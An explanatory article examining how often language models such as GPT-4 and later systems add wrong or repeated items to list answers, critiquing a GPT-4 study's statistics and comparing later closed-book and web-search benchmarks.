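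The researchers had Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web, look for credible information about each answer and then label the answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. This was an easy way to judge more than twelve thousand answers. However, Microsoft had built Copilot on GPT-4, so Copilot and the model being tested had been trained on much the same text. When a search found nothing useful, Copilot could easily have labeled a wrong answer correct because its training had led it to the same mistake.

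Wen and colleagues also hired 11 annotators with master's degrees. They worked on a separate experiment, in which a smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B, suggested further answers to 200 of the questions. The annotators reviewed Copilot's verdicts on those suggestions, made sure that its references were credible and decided whether each answer was true. The paper doesn't describe a similar review of the labels for GPT-4's own answers, which the 40.15% is based on. People may have looked at some of those answers too, because the paper gives the expense of human annotation as its reason for testing only one model. The paper also doesn't report how often the annotators overruled Copilot, which would have given at least a rough error rate for the labels.

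At least one of the published labels looks wrong. GPT-4 listed Portsmouth Harbor Light among the lighthouses on Atlantic islands, and when the researchers asked which island, it named New Castle Island in New Hampshire. The paper counts this as false information, but the lighthouse stands in the town of New Castle, which lies entirely on islands. The label is defensible only if an island at the mouth of a river is not in the ocean, and the question is unclear about that. According to the notes released with the data, the contents may be inaccurate and users should verify every answer before accepting it.

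### What Copilot found

The paper breaks down the labels for the tail answers as follows. The last column applies the percentages to a tail of average length.

| Label | Share of tail answers | Answers out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.85% | 7.8 |
| Incorrect | 31.60% | 4.1 |
| Unverifiable | 8.55% | 1.1 |
| Unqualified (incorrect or unverifiable) | 40.15% | 5.2 |

About three in five answers at the end of a list were correct, even after the researchers had twice asked GPT-4 to extend it. About a fifth of the unqualified answers were unverifiable, so some of those may be true. If the labels are right, between 31.60% and 40.15% of the answers at the end of the list were false.

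The 82.90% is a per-question rate: Wen and colleagues found at least one unqualified answer for 790 questions and none for 163. They labelled only the tails of the lists, so some of those 163 lists may contain unqualified answers earlier on. If the labels are right, the share of whole lists with at least one unqualified answer is therefore at least 82.90%.

False alarms could inflate this rate considerably. If Copilot wrongly flagged 5% of good answers at random, it would flag at least one answer in 49% of tails that had no bad ones. Missing bad answers does less to lower the rate, because a question with six bad answers still counts as spoiled if Copilot misses two of them.

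### Errors cluster in some questions

The two rates together show something that neither shows alone. If every tail answer had a 40.15% chance of being unqualified, regardless of the other answers on its list, the share of questions with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.4015)¹³ = 99.9%.

If unqualified answers were spread at random, only about one of the 953 questions would have none in its tail. But 163 questions (17.1%) had none, so the unqualified answers must be concentrated in some of the questions. In the 790 questions that had any, they made up about 48% of the tail (40.15 divided by 82.90), or roughly six answers in 13, provided that tails with no unqualified answers were about as long as the others.

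Variation in tail length can't explain the gap, even though thirteen is only the average and shorter tails are more likely to be clean. The five sample tails in the paper have 7 to 15 answers, and if errors were independent, a tail of 7 would be clean only 2.8% of the time. Short tails could produce the 17.1% on their own only if more than a quarter of all questions had a tail of a single answer, which would mean lists of about four items after three rounds of asking.

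The published totals don't show how the errors are spread over the questions, because at least two different models fit them equally well. In the first, each question has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). With a mean of 40.15% and 13 answers per question, parameters of about 0.6 and 0.9 reproduce the 17.1% of questions with no errors. The correlation between two answers to the same question is then 0.4. Many questions have very few errors and many have a great number, and in about 6% of questions all 13 answers are unqualified. In the second model, which is much simpler, GPT-4 made no errors on 17% of the questions and had the same 48% error rate on all the rest. The labels for individual answers could distinguish between the two models, since they show how many questions have one unqualified answer and how many have twelve.

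Clustering also means that most tails could be far from 40.15%, which is an average over all of them. A reader who gets a clean tail might conclude that GPT-4 is reliable on lists, even though half the answers on another subject could be useless.

The per-question rate also depends on how many answers the researchers label. In the beta model, labelling 5 answers per question instead of 13 would reduce the rate from 83% to 71%, even though GPT-4's answers would be no better. So a per-question rate from a study with shorter lists isn't directly comparable with the 82.90%.

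### From the last quarter to the whole list

Since the tail is a quarter of the list, the unqualified share of the whole list is

0.25 × 40.15% + 0.75 × e,

where e is the unqualified share of the first three quarters. Nobody has published a value for e, so the table shows the result for several possible ones.

| Unqualified share of the first three quarters | Unqualified share of the whole list | Unqualified answers out of 52 |
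|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 18% | 9 |
| 20% | 25% | 13 |
| 30% | 33% | 17 |
| 40.15% | 40% | 21 |

About 10% of the whole list would be unqualified if all the early answers were correct, and about 40% if they were as bad as the tail. Anyone who quotes 40.15% as GPT-4's error rate on list questions is assuming the early answers were as bad as the tail, which goes against the researchers' reason for labelling only the tail.

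But the early answers were not all correct either. The paper prints three of GPT-4's lists in full, and one answers a request for world capitals where more than two languages are official. The request is unclear about whether to count the languages of the city or the country. Brussels, for example, has two official languages, while Belgium has three. Even on the more generous reading, which counts the country's languages, five of the first ten answers are wrong. The list starts with two of these, London, which has only one official language by any usual count, and Montreal, which is not a capital. The other three are Ottawa, because Canada has only two official languages, and Johannesburg and Biel/Bienne, which are not capitals.

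The end of that list is even worse. On the same generous reading, at most three of the last 17 answers (Quito, Port Vila and Wellington) could reasonably be counted as correct. The others include Cairo, Lisbon and Moscow. This is consistent with lists getting worse as they go on, and it also shows how one badly answered question can contribute far more than its share of errors.

In the list of lighthouses, however, the last entries are no worse than the first. At least seven of the first thirteen are not on an Atlantic island. Pemaquid Point Light and Portland Head Light, the first two, are on the mainland of Maine, and the Tower of Hercules is on the mainland of Spain. St. George Reef Light is in the Pacific, off California, Lindau Lighthouse is on Lake Constance, and the lighthouses of Genoa and Alexandria are on the Mediterranean. Of the 24 entries in the last quarter, about half are wrong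 if the Baltic and the Gulf of Mexico don't count as part of the Atlantic, and about a quarter are wrong if they do. Since early answers aren't always better than late ones, 40% is not a strict upper limit for the whole list.

We can't estimate e from three lists out of 953, particularly since Wen and colleagues printed these three to illustrate GPT-4's mistakes. But the three do show that some lists have errors near the start, so the whole-list rate must be above 10%, and it is probably below 40%. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred early answers would narrow this range considerably.

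### The effect of asking for more

If GPT-4's three replies were about equally long, each had about 17 answers, and all 13 tail answers came from the last reply. The 40.15% would then describe what GPT-4 produced when asked for more a second time, whereas most people ask a question once and read the reply. The wording of the follow-up request also implies that more correct answers exist, which is true of Australian animals but not of every question in the set.

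Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how length affects the accuracy of GPT-4o, a later model. They asked for biographies of the 183 people used in FActScore, varying only the requested length, and checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, a Google search. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Assuming that facts are spread evenly through a long biography and that its first 100 words are as accurate as a short one, about 10.5% of the facts in the other 400 words were unsupported, compared with 5.5% in the first 100.

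That is nearly double, but still far from 40%. Some of the gap may come from the difference between the models, and some from the task. A list item has to meet several conditions at once, while a fact in a biography only has to be true. A writer who runs out of facts about an actor's childhood can also move on to the films, but a list question may have no correct answers left. Probably far fewer than 67 capitals meet the conditions in the question about official languages, in which case GPT-4's list of 67 had to contain many errors, however much the model knew about those countries.

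Zhao and colleagues explain the biographies similarly, attributing the decline in accuracy mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. In support of this, accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several.

They also tested whether one error leads to others, which could also have explained the clustering in GPT-4's lists. In one experiment, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue the text. After a false first sentence, 91.17% of the facts in the rest of the text were supported, compared with 90.79% after the original one. They also calculated the correlation between errors within a biography, which was about 0.1 for consecutive facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

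These results don't conflict with a correlation of 0.4 between answers to the same question. Zhao and colleagues measured errors relative to each biography's own average, so a biography with mistakes throughout would not raise their figure. If lists behave like biographies, the clustering comes mostly from differences between questions, such as how many correct answers exist and how vague the conditions are. But lists may behave differently, because each item serves as an example for the next. A model that has wrongly included Montreal in a list of capitals may be more likely to add Biel/Bienne.

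### Repeated items

A longer list does not always contain more answers. On the vitamin A list, seven of the last 20 items repeat earlier ones, sometimes with a slightly different spelling: cantaloupe, honeydew melon, guava, papaya, passion fruit, kiwi and raspberry. The list has 78 entries but at most 71 different foods. Repeats on the lighthouse list are harder to spot because the names differ. Number 8 is "Ouessant Lighthouse" and number 89 is "Ushant Island Lighthouse", but Ouessant is the French name for Ushant. Cape Hatteras Lighthouse also appears again as "Hatteras Island Lighthouse".

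A repeated answer counts twice, so a good one lowers the error rate of the tail and a bad one raises it. The vitamin A list repeats papaya and cantaloupe, which are sources of vitamin A, and raspberries, which are not. On balance, repeats probably lower the measured rate, because they come from the earlier part of the list, which is usually more accurate. If a fifth of all tail answers were repeats and 15% of those were unqualified, the rate among the new answers would be 46%, not 40%. Repeats also change which answers count as the tail. Without the seven duplicates, the last quarter of the vitamin A list would start earlier, at zucchini (number 54), and include strawberries and cucumbers.

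Nobody has reported how common repeats are in the whole dataset, but another part of the study suggests that they became frequent when GPT-4 had to produce more answers. When the researchers showed it the existing answers as examples and asked for more, 53.5% of the words in the new answers duplicated the old ones, by the researchers' measure of overlap. They also tried to get more variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model more likely to choose improbable words, but GPT-4's text became scrambled after a few words.

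Some newer models also carry false items from one reply into the next. *HalluHard* (2026), a test with multi-turn conversations, counts how many incorrect references in a model's first reply reappear later. On research questions, GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (5.35%), and GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20.48%). If researchers join several replies into one list, as Wen and colleagues did, each repeat counts as another error unless they remove it.

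### How often GPT-4 stopped

On about 7% of the questions, or roughly 67 of the 953, GPT-4 replied that it had already listed all the correct answers. Wen and colleagues found these cases by searching its replies for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm afraid". The 7% is approximate because this search misses cases where GPT-4 stopped without apologising and can pick up apologies for something else.

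Wen and colleagues treat these replies as admissions that GPT-4 had reached the limit of its knowledge. But a model can run out of answers it knows before it has listed every correct one. The reply they quote is that, to the best of GPT-4's knowledge, its list includes all the correct answers. That would be a sensible reply to a question about the 88 constellations, but it would be false for the animals unique to Australia and might lead a reader to stop looking. A more useful reply would be that other correct answers exist but the model can't name them reliably.

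The paper concludes that in the remaining questions GPT-4 failed to recognise its limits and went on giving unqualified answers. This is too strong, because by the paper's own figures GPT-4 did not admit its limits in about 93% of questions, but only 82.90% had an unqualified answer in the tail. In at least 10% of questions, GPT-4 kept going and Copilot found nothing wrong with the labelled answers, so it was right to continue. But if all 67 admissions came from questions with no unqualified answers in the tail, there would still be 790 others in which the model continued past the point where it should have stopped, or had made its mistakes even earlier.

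### Sampling error and the choice of one model

Wen and colleagues say in their NeurIPS methods checklist that they did not report error bars because checking the results takes manual work and would be expensive to repeat. But the sampling error can be estimated from the published figures. For the 82.90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. For the 40.15%, the margin is 0.9 points if all 12,400 answers are treated as independent, which is too small because answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together. With the correlation of 0.4 from the beta model, the margin is 2.1 points, and it would be only 3.1 if every tail were entirely good or entirely bad.

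Sampling error is therefore a minor problem, and the quality of the labels matters more. If Copilot caught every bad answer but wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, a true rate of 33.5% would produce the observed 40.15%, almost seven points higher. The study has no measured error rate for Copilot, so the observed rate can't be corrected. Errors are easier to account for in ListQA, because Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's audit found an error rate of 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 3.2%.

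Testing only one model also makes a high error rate hard to interpret, because either a weak model or hard questions could cause it. Testing several models would have shown whether they all failed on some of the same questions, which would suggest that those questions were hard, or whether they failed on different ones. ListQA reports results for 34 models, but the GPT-4 study tested only one, so its 40.15% applies only to that model, on one set of deliberately difficult questions, asked in one way. Wen and colleagues have released the questions, so anyone can test a current model on them, but a fair comparison would need the same three rounds of requests and a judge with an error rate similar to Copilot's.

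## How often later models err on list questions

Newer tests cover many more models than the GPT-4 study did, but they use different questions and count errors differently. In closed-book tests, where the model answers from memory, strong models from early 2026 still got more than half of their items wrong. Models that search the web while compiling a list do much better, although many of their lists still contain a mistake or leave something out.

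### Closed-book scores on ListQA

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published ListQA in October 2026 with results for 34 models, the newest from that spring. The reference answers are short, averaging 4.67 items. Roughly 60% of the questions ask only for names. The others also ask for details about each name, such as the year a stadium opened and its capacity.

The researchers tested some models with extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the leading models.

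| Model | Extended reasoning | All questions | Names only | Names with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 35.0 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, and 16 of the 31 models tested that way scored below 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 24 points, but it can't run without reasoning, and the researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, reasoning probably explains only a small part of the lead, because it raised the scores of the eight models tested both ways by 2.7 to 9.2 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was on its low reasoning setting. More likely, Gemini 3.1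 Pro has memorized more facts.

### How many of the items are wrong

F1 doesn't show how many items are wrong, but precision does. The best precision figures come from the sample that people graded by hand.

| Model | Answers graded | Items per answer | Precision | Items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 180 | 5.0 | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 200 | 5.4 | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 191 | 7.0 | 15.5% | 84.5% |

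Because these figures are averages over questions, they also give a minimum for the share of answers that contain a wrong item. An answer with no wrong items has a precision of 100%, so if more than 38.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers had contained no wrong items, its average precision would have been above 38.5%. At least 61.5% of its answers therefore contained a wrong item, and for GPT-5.4 the minimum is 65.4%.

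Many of these items are only partly wrong, such as a correct stadium with the wrong capacity. Questions that ask for details make up half of the hand-graded sample, compared with about 40% of the full test. The three models did badly even on questions that ask only for names, with an average F1 of 0.406 from human grading, and they averaged 0.185 on the rest.

A program also computes precision on all 9,045 ListQA questions by looking for each name and each detail in the reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 63.7 and GPT-5.4 gets 44.2. These figures are less reliable than the human ones because the program gives credit for fragments. On questions that ask for details, the small model Ministral 3 14B has a string-match precision of 54.8 but an F1 of 2.6, because it nearly always left the details out and the program gave it credit for the names alone.

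The string-match scores are more useful for comparing the same model under different settings. Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision by 8.6 points and its recall by 5.2. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's precision by 5.2 points and its recall by 3.0. In both models, reasoning reduced the share of wrong items more than it increased the share of correct items found.

Some of the items marked wrong are defensible. One question asks which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won as of 2024, and the reference answer lists the four that went to the 2022 film. Qwen 3.5 122B named all four and added Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, for a precision of 4/7. But a 1930 film with the same title won the awards for best picture and best director, and the question could refer to either film, so only Best Sound is wrong for both.

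### The effect of the format rules and of never declining

ListQA's instructions are to give a numbered list of 3 to 10 items. This format lowers the strong models' F1 only slightly. Answers without a list score zero, but they made up only 1.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers without reasoning and 4.4% with it. If those 4.4% had been as good as the rest, its score with reasoning would have been less than 2 points higher.

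Using the wrong kind of list matters even less when a question asks only for names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added unrequested details to nearly every such list and got a format score of 3.8 out of 100, but its F1 on the same questions was 48.4. Omitting requested details matters more, but that is a failure to answer the question as well as a formatting mistake.

A bigger problem is that F1 gives no credit for declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39.2% of the questions because the judge accepted none of the items in its answers. Its average F1 was 57 on the remaining questions and 34.6 overall. If it had replied "I don't know" to every question on which it scored zero, its overall F1 would have been the same, but readers would have seen far fewer false items.

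F1 also rewards guessing. Suppose a model has given g items, c of them correct, to a question with t reference answers, so that its F1 is 2c/(g + t). If it adds another item that has a probability p of being correct, its expected F1 becomes

2(c + p)/(g + t + 1).

This is higher than before whenever p is greater than c/(g + t), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.36, a guess is worth adding if it has more than an 18% chance of being right. A model tuned to maximise F1 would therefore include many items to which it assigned less than a 50% chance of being right. The models in this test were not told how they would be scored, but the instruction to give at least three items also encourages them to include doubtful ones. Nobody has rerun the test with permission to give fewer items or none, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be large, since some models fairly often gave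 fewer than three items despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only one or two in 12.1% of its answers.

### Which questions are harder

About 70% of ListQA's questions specify a period, such as 2017 to 2024. Every model did better on the remaining questions, which concern facts that no longer change. The models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia, but these hardly affect the overall scores because 78% of the questions are about the United States. A user in Nairobi who asks about local matters will probably get more errors than average. However, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that they asked everything in English, and local sources may be in other languages.

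Scores were usually only 1 to 3 points lower on questions with four or more reference answers than on questions with three. But no question had more than eight reference answers, so this result can't show whether a current model would still get worse towards the end of a list of 50.

Models can also list the right items in the wrong order. When asked for the first five jersey numbers that the Houston Rockets retired, in order of the ceremonies, GPT-5.4 mini got all five numbers right but put only one in the right place. Across all the questions that require an order, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 dropped from 55.5 to 43.1 when the position of each item counted.

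### Longer sets with a known end

The list questions in KnowledgeBerg, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, have longer sets of answers, such as the constellations. The researchers gave them to 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. F1 ranged from 5.26 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, to 36.88 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Only one other model scored above 30.

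Newer models did not always do better. Llama 3.3, from 2024, scored three times as high as Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model that got 12.16. Three of the Qwen models also appear in ListQA's no-reasoning results, and they scored similarly on both tests.

| Model | ListQA F1 | KnowledgeBerg F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 13.4 | 14.3 |

Models may know the standard sets in KnowledgeBerg better than the award nominees and sports results in ListQA, but KnowledgeBerg's sets are longer, which leaves more to recall. For these three models, the two differences seem roughly to cancel out.

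The main results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so the number of false items is very uncertain. For a given F1, precision is lowest when recall is perfect, where it equals F1/(2 − F1). Llama's average F1 of 36.88 is compatible with an average precision from 23% to 100%. Its lists may have been mostly wrong, or nearly all correct but incomplete.

The evidence for stronger models is only indirect. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require knowing a whole set to answer reliably, for example to count its members. Gemini 3 Flash answered 65.24% of these correctly, compared with 44.19% for the best open-weight model. The researchers examined 100 of its mistakes and attributed 42 to missing knowledge and 38 to faulty reasoning. These results suggest that Gemini's knowledge of the sets has gaps too, but they can't be converted into an error rate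 for lists. Among the open-weight models, how well a model listed a set had almost no correlation with whether it answered the related multiple-choice questions correctly.

### Lists compiled with web search

A search agent is a model that runs searches, reads pages and decides what to look for next, often dozens of times, before it answers. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 900 questions. One asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The named source and exact thresholds give the question a complete answer that a grader can check. Three reviewers also researched each question without seeing the original answer, and the team dropped any that turned out to be ambiguous.

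The paper sorts each answer into one of four groups. The table shows results for the two best systems. The share of partly correct answers was calculated by subtracting the other three groups from the total.

| Result | Gemini Deep Research Agent | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right set | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| Every right item, plus wrong ones | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Some right items missing | 13.7% | 12.6% |
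| Nothing right | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Average F1 | 81.9 | 79.0 |

Gemini's F1 is almost 16 points higher than its share of perfect answers, which is 66.1%, because F1 gives partial credit for lists that are nearly right. The share of perfect answers is more informative for someone who plans to use a list without checking it.

These groups also show that between 10.3% and 33.9% of Gemini's answers contained a wrong item. The exact rate is unclear because the partly correct answers may have contained wrong items, and most of the answers with nothing right presumably did, although that last group also includes replies that no answer exists. Some of the 900 questions have a single answer, and some of the sets are tiny. In a sample of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, one "set" question gives the number of items to find by asking for "the two songs" by an artist that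 went viral on TikTok.

Models that can search still make mistakes. GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists in an Oxford manuscript collection had never held a certain professorship. It found the right list of botanists but didn't remove the ones who had held the post. On a question about freight in the European Union, the Gemini agent found the countries that met the conditions but couldn't find the figures it needed to rank them, so it estimated them and got the ranking wrong.

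Scores have risen quickly since then. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of its model, gives DeepSearchQA F1 scores of 95.0 for Kimi K3, 94.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 40.2 in the original paper. A gain this large over a few releases is probably due in large part to the search tools the models use, as well as to the models themselves.

Moonshot AI's results do not include the share of perfect lists, but the average F1 can be used to work out the minimum share with errors. A perfect answer scores 100, so Kimi K3's average of 95.0 means that at least 5% of its answers had something wrong or missing. The actual share depends on how bad those answers were. In the earlier results, Gemini's imperfect answers had an average F1 of about 47. If Kimi K3's had the same average, about 9% of its answers were imperfect. If they averaged 80, the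 share was 25%.

### Large tables

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires much longer answers than *DeepSearchQA*. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and in each one an agent has to fill in a whole table. One table has 533 rows and lists the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025. The researchers discarded any task that a model could complete from memory. People took an average of 2.33 hours and consulted about 44 web pages per task.

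Wong and colleagues score each table by its cells, by its rows, and by whether the entire table is right. In 2025 the best system got 5.1% of the tables entirely right, although its F1 for cells was 57.3. Another system had a higher cell F1, 62.2, but got only 3.6% of the tables entirely right.

Most of that difference comes from the size of the tables. The English answers have 939 cells on average. If each cell independently had a 99% chance of being right, a table of that size would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being perfect. Even at 99.9%, the chance would be only 39%. The success rate can therefore be near zero even when tables are mostly right, though the cell scores show that these were not. The agents' recall was also well below their precision, so they left out more than they got wrong.

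Ten people each did two of the tasks alone, with any tools they liked, and got 20% of the tasks completely right. Their F1 was 82.4 for cells and 69.2 for rows. By July 2026 agents had nearly matched them on cells. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system in which several agents share the work. It scored 80.3 for cells but only 56.5 for rows, and the row score was almost 13 points below the human one. LLM Stats' *WideSearch* leaderboard gives a similar score, 80.8%, for the model Kimi K2.6. The leaderboard doesn't name the measure, but a score that high is almost certainly F1 for cells.

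In the tables from *SearchOS-V1*, 16.1% of the cells were wrong, but 41.0% of the rows contained at least one error. A row is the closest thing in these tables to a list item, since it gives the details of one concert or company. The row figure is therefore the better guide to how many entries a reader would have to correct.

More searching made the new system's tables more complete but barely more accurate. Its recall for cells was 5.5 points higher than that of the best competing system in the comparison, and its precision was 0.1 points higher.

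*SearchOS-V1* also gives results for GISA, a set of 373 search questions that includes plain lists as well as tables. Its system scored an F1 of 76.5 on unordered sets, 13.4 points above the next best system, and 68.1 on ordered lists. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) extends the WideSearch design to tasks in which the agent must first work out, over several steps, which items belong in the table. It adds a separate score for identifying those items, which helps distinguish, for example, a table about the wrong companies from one with the right companies but wrong details.

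### The newest models, and comparison with GPT-4

The newest models in the closed-book results are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest in the search results are Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Neither set of results covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Their error rates may well be lower, given how fast the search scores rose during the year.

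General statements about factuality don't establish how often later models err on list questions. Anthropic, for example, describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is a broad judgment about the model's behaviour and doesn't give a rate for questions with many answers. Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 28.0 on ListQA, which left a lot of room for improvement.

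The table sets the GPT-4 study's two rates beside the nearest equivalents from the later tests.

| System and test | Source of answers | Items marked bad | Answers with at least one bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, last quarter of long lists | memory | 40.15% | 82.90% |
| GPT-5.4, ListQA | memory | 65.4% | at least 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ListQA | memory | 61.5% | at least 61.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent, DeepSearchQA | web search | not reported | 10.3% to 33.9% |
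| Cooperating agents, WideSearch | web search | 41.0% of rows | not reported |

Only the ListQA rows measure the share of bad items in closed-book answers, as the GPT-4 study did, but they do not show that models have become worse. ListQA's questions focus on recent and fairly obscure facts, and many require several details to be right at once. ListQA also marks a correct item wrong if the reference answer lacks it. The GPT-4 figure, however, comes only from the ends of long lists, where errors are probably more common.

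The search results can't be compared with the GPT-4 study, because GPT-4 had to answer from memory. They show how well a reader can do today with the right tool, not how much more a model can answer from memory. F1 scores from any of these tests can't be compared with the 40.15% either, because F1 also falls when a model leaves out correct answers.

These later results also lack a common reference point, because none of them includes GPT-4-Turbo, whose score on ListQA could be 10 or 30. It is therefore unknown how much closed-book lists have improved since 2024, although lists compiled with search have clearly improved.

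## Why models keep adding wrong items

Language models often keep adding items after they have listed every answer they know. Researchers have proposed several explanations, from gaps in what models learned to the way developers score their tests. These explanations overlap, and many experiments support more than one, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Rare facts

A model listing animals unique to Australia usually starts with familiar ones such as koalas, which thousands of web pages mention. As the list grows, it has to rely on facts it seldom saw in training, such as those about an obscure skink that may appear on only a few pages. *PhantomBench* (2026), a set of test questions about concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Models also respond to the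 invented concepts much as they do to rare ones.

Models scored 34 to 65 points higher on ListQA when they had the Wikipedia page, which shows how much missing facts matter for lists. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran kept the format rules and scoring the same and told the models to use only the page. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with the page | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
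| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 falls 65.4 points short of a perfect score when it answers from memory. Giving it the page recovers 50.1 of those points, or about three quarters. Failures of composition, which means picking out the right facts and arranging them as a list, account for at most the other 15.3 points. Some of those points have other causes, such as the judge's mistakes and the 2% of questions for which the researchers could not match a page.

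Gemma 4 31B and Magistral Small score almost the same from memory, but Gemma leads by 17 points when both are given the page. Two models can therefore get similar scores when both lack the facts, even if one is much better at composing a list. Part of Gemma's lead may come from the longest pages, since Magistral could take in only half as much text.

However, the page also shows the model where the list ends, because it contains the table from which the annotators took the answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing when to stop rather than from the missing facts. The test also doesn't measure how often each fact appeared in training, so the evidence that rarity causes the errors is indirect. For example, every model did better on facts that no longer change, which more texts probably repeat.

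The rarity of facts can't explain every wrong item. For *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues wrote 95 list questions about things the web mentions very often, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and had models complete a list of up to 25 answers to each. The rings have only five colours, so a model that fills all 25 places has to repeat itself or write something false, however common the facts are. Missing knowledge explains why a model runs out of correct answers, but it doesn't explain why the model then continues the list.

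### Several conditions at once

Many wrong items fit the topic but fail one of the question's conditions, like *Wonderlus*, which competed for the Silwerskerm Award but didn't win. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give other examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the Midwest regional team of a 2018 college basketball tournament, an honorary selection of the best players. It included Grayson Allen, who wasn't selected but played for Duke with three players who were. When asked which large stadiums opened in California between 2017 and 2024, Qwen 3.5 35B included Angel Stadium, which opened in 1966.

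Models probably add wrong items partly because the topic of a question makes all related names more likely, whether or not they meet the question's other conditions. Articles about a film award mention the losers along with the winners, so a model learns to associate both with the award. To leave out the losers, it also needs information about which films won. If an award had 20 nominees and 4 winners, and a model remembered only the nominations, about one in five of the films it listed as winners would be correct.

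ListQA's scores seem to support this explanation, because every model did worse on questions that ask for details about each name than on questions that ask only for names. The table shows the difference in F1 points.

| Model | Gap from memory | Gap with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 4.6 | 15.0 |

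But the gap between harder and easier questions when models answer from memory is weak evidence about the effect of conditions, because the harder questions differ mainly in asking for more details, and some of the easier ones also have several conditions. One easier question asks for Bruno Mars songs that were nominated for a particular award between 2010 and 2024 and on which he was both performer and choreographer.

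The scoring also widens the gap, because an item counts only if every requested detail is right. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct city, year and capacity for the Chase Center arena, but got no credit because it named only one of the two home teams. If a model gets a name right 45% of the time and, when it does, independently gets each of two details right 75% of the time, only about 25% of its items will be completely right. That drop is about as large as the one between GPT-5.4's scores of 44.5 and 24.9, even though combining conditions is no harder for the model in this example.

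Claude's gap almost disappears when it gets the page, which means that it can apply the conditions and fill in the details when it has the facts. Strong models therefore seem to fail conditions mostly because they lack facts. For example, a model can recall that a film competed for an award but not whether it won. Small models also have trouble combining the conditions and details. Ministral's gap grows when it gets the page, although its scores from memory were too close to zero to leave much room for a gap.

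Sometimes a model has the fact that rules an item out but produces it only after starting to list the item. In its entry for Angel Stadium, for example, Qwen wrote that the original building dated from 1966, then added a correction and started the list again. This fits the finding that models often answer better when a question covers only one item.

### No stopping rule

A half-finished list doesn't show how many correct answers are left. A model may have learned that there are 88 constellations, but for most questions it has no such number. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) argue that a model writing a list freely has no principled way to tell when the list is complete, so it both misses items and repeats them. They think limits on answer length make this worse, but that removing the limits would not solve it.

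Their experiment supports only part of this, because its results concern omissions, not false items. They had models find all the components of a certain kind, such as sensors, in the descriptions of systems in patents. A single request found 65.6% of the components on average, while pooling the answers to four separate requests found 92.1%. The models had therefore stopped too early, even though they had the document. If each request had missed components purely at random, four requests would have found 98.6%, so some components were probably hard to find every time.

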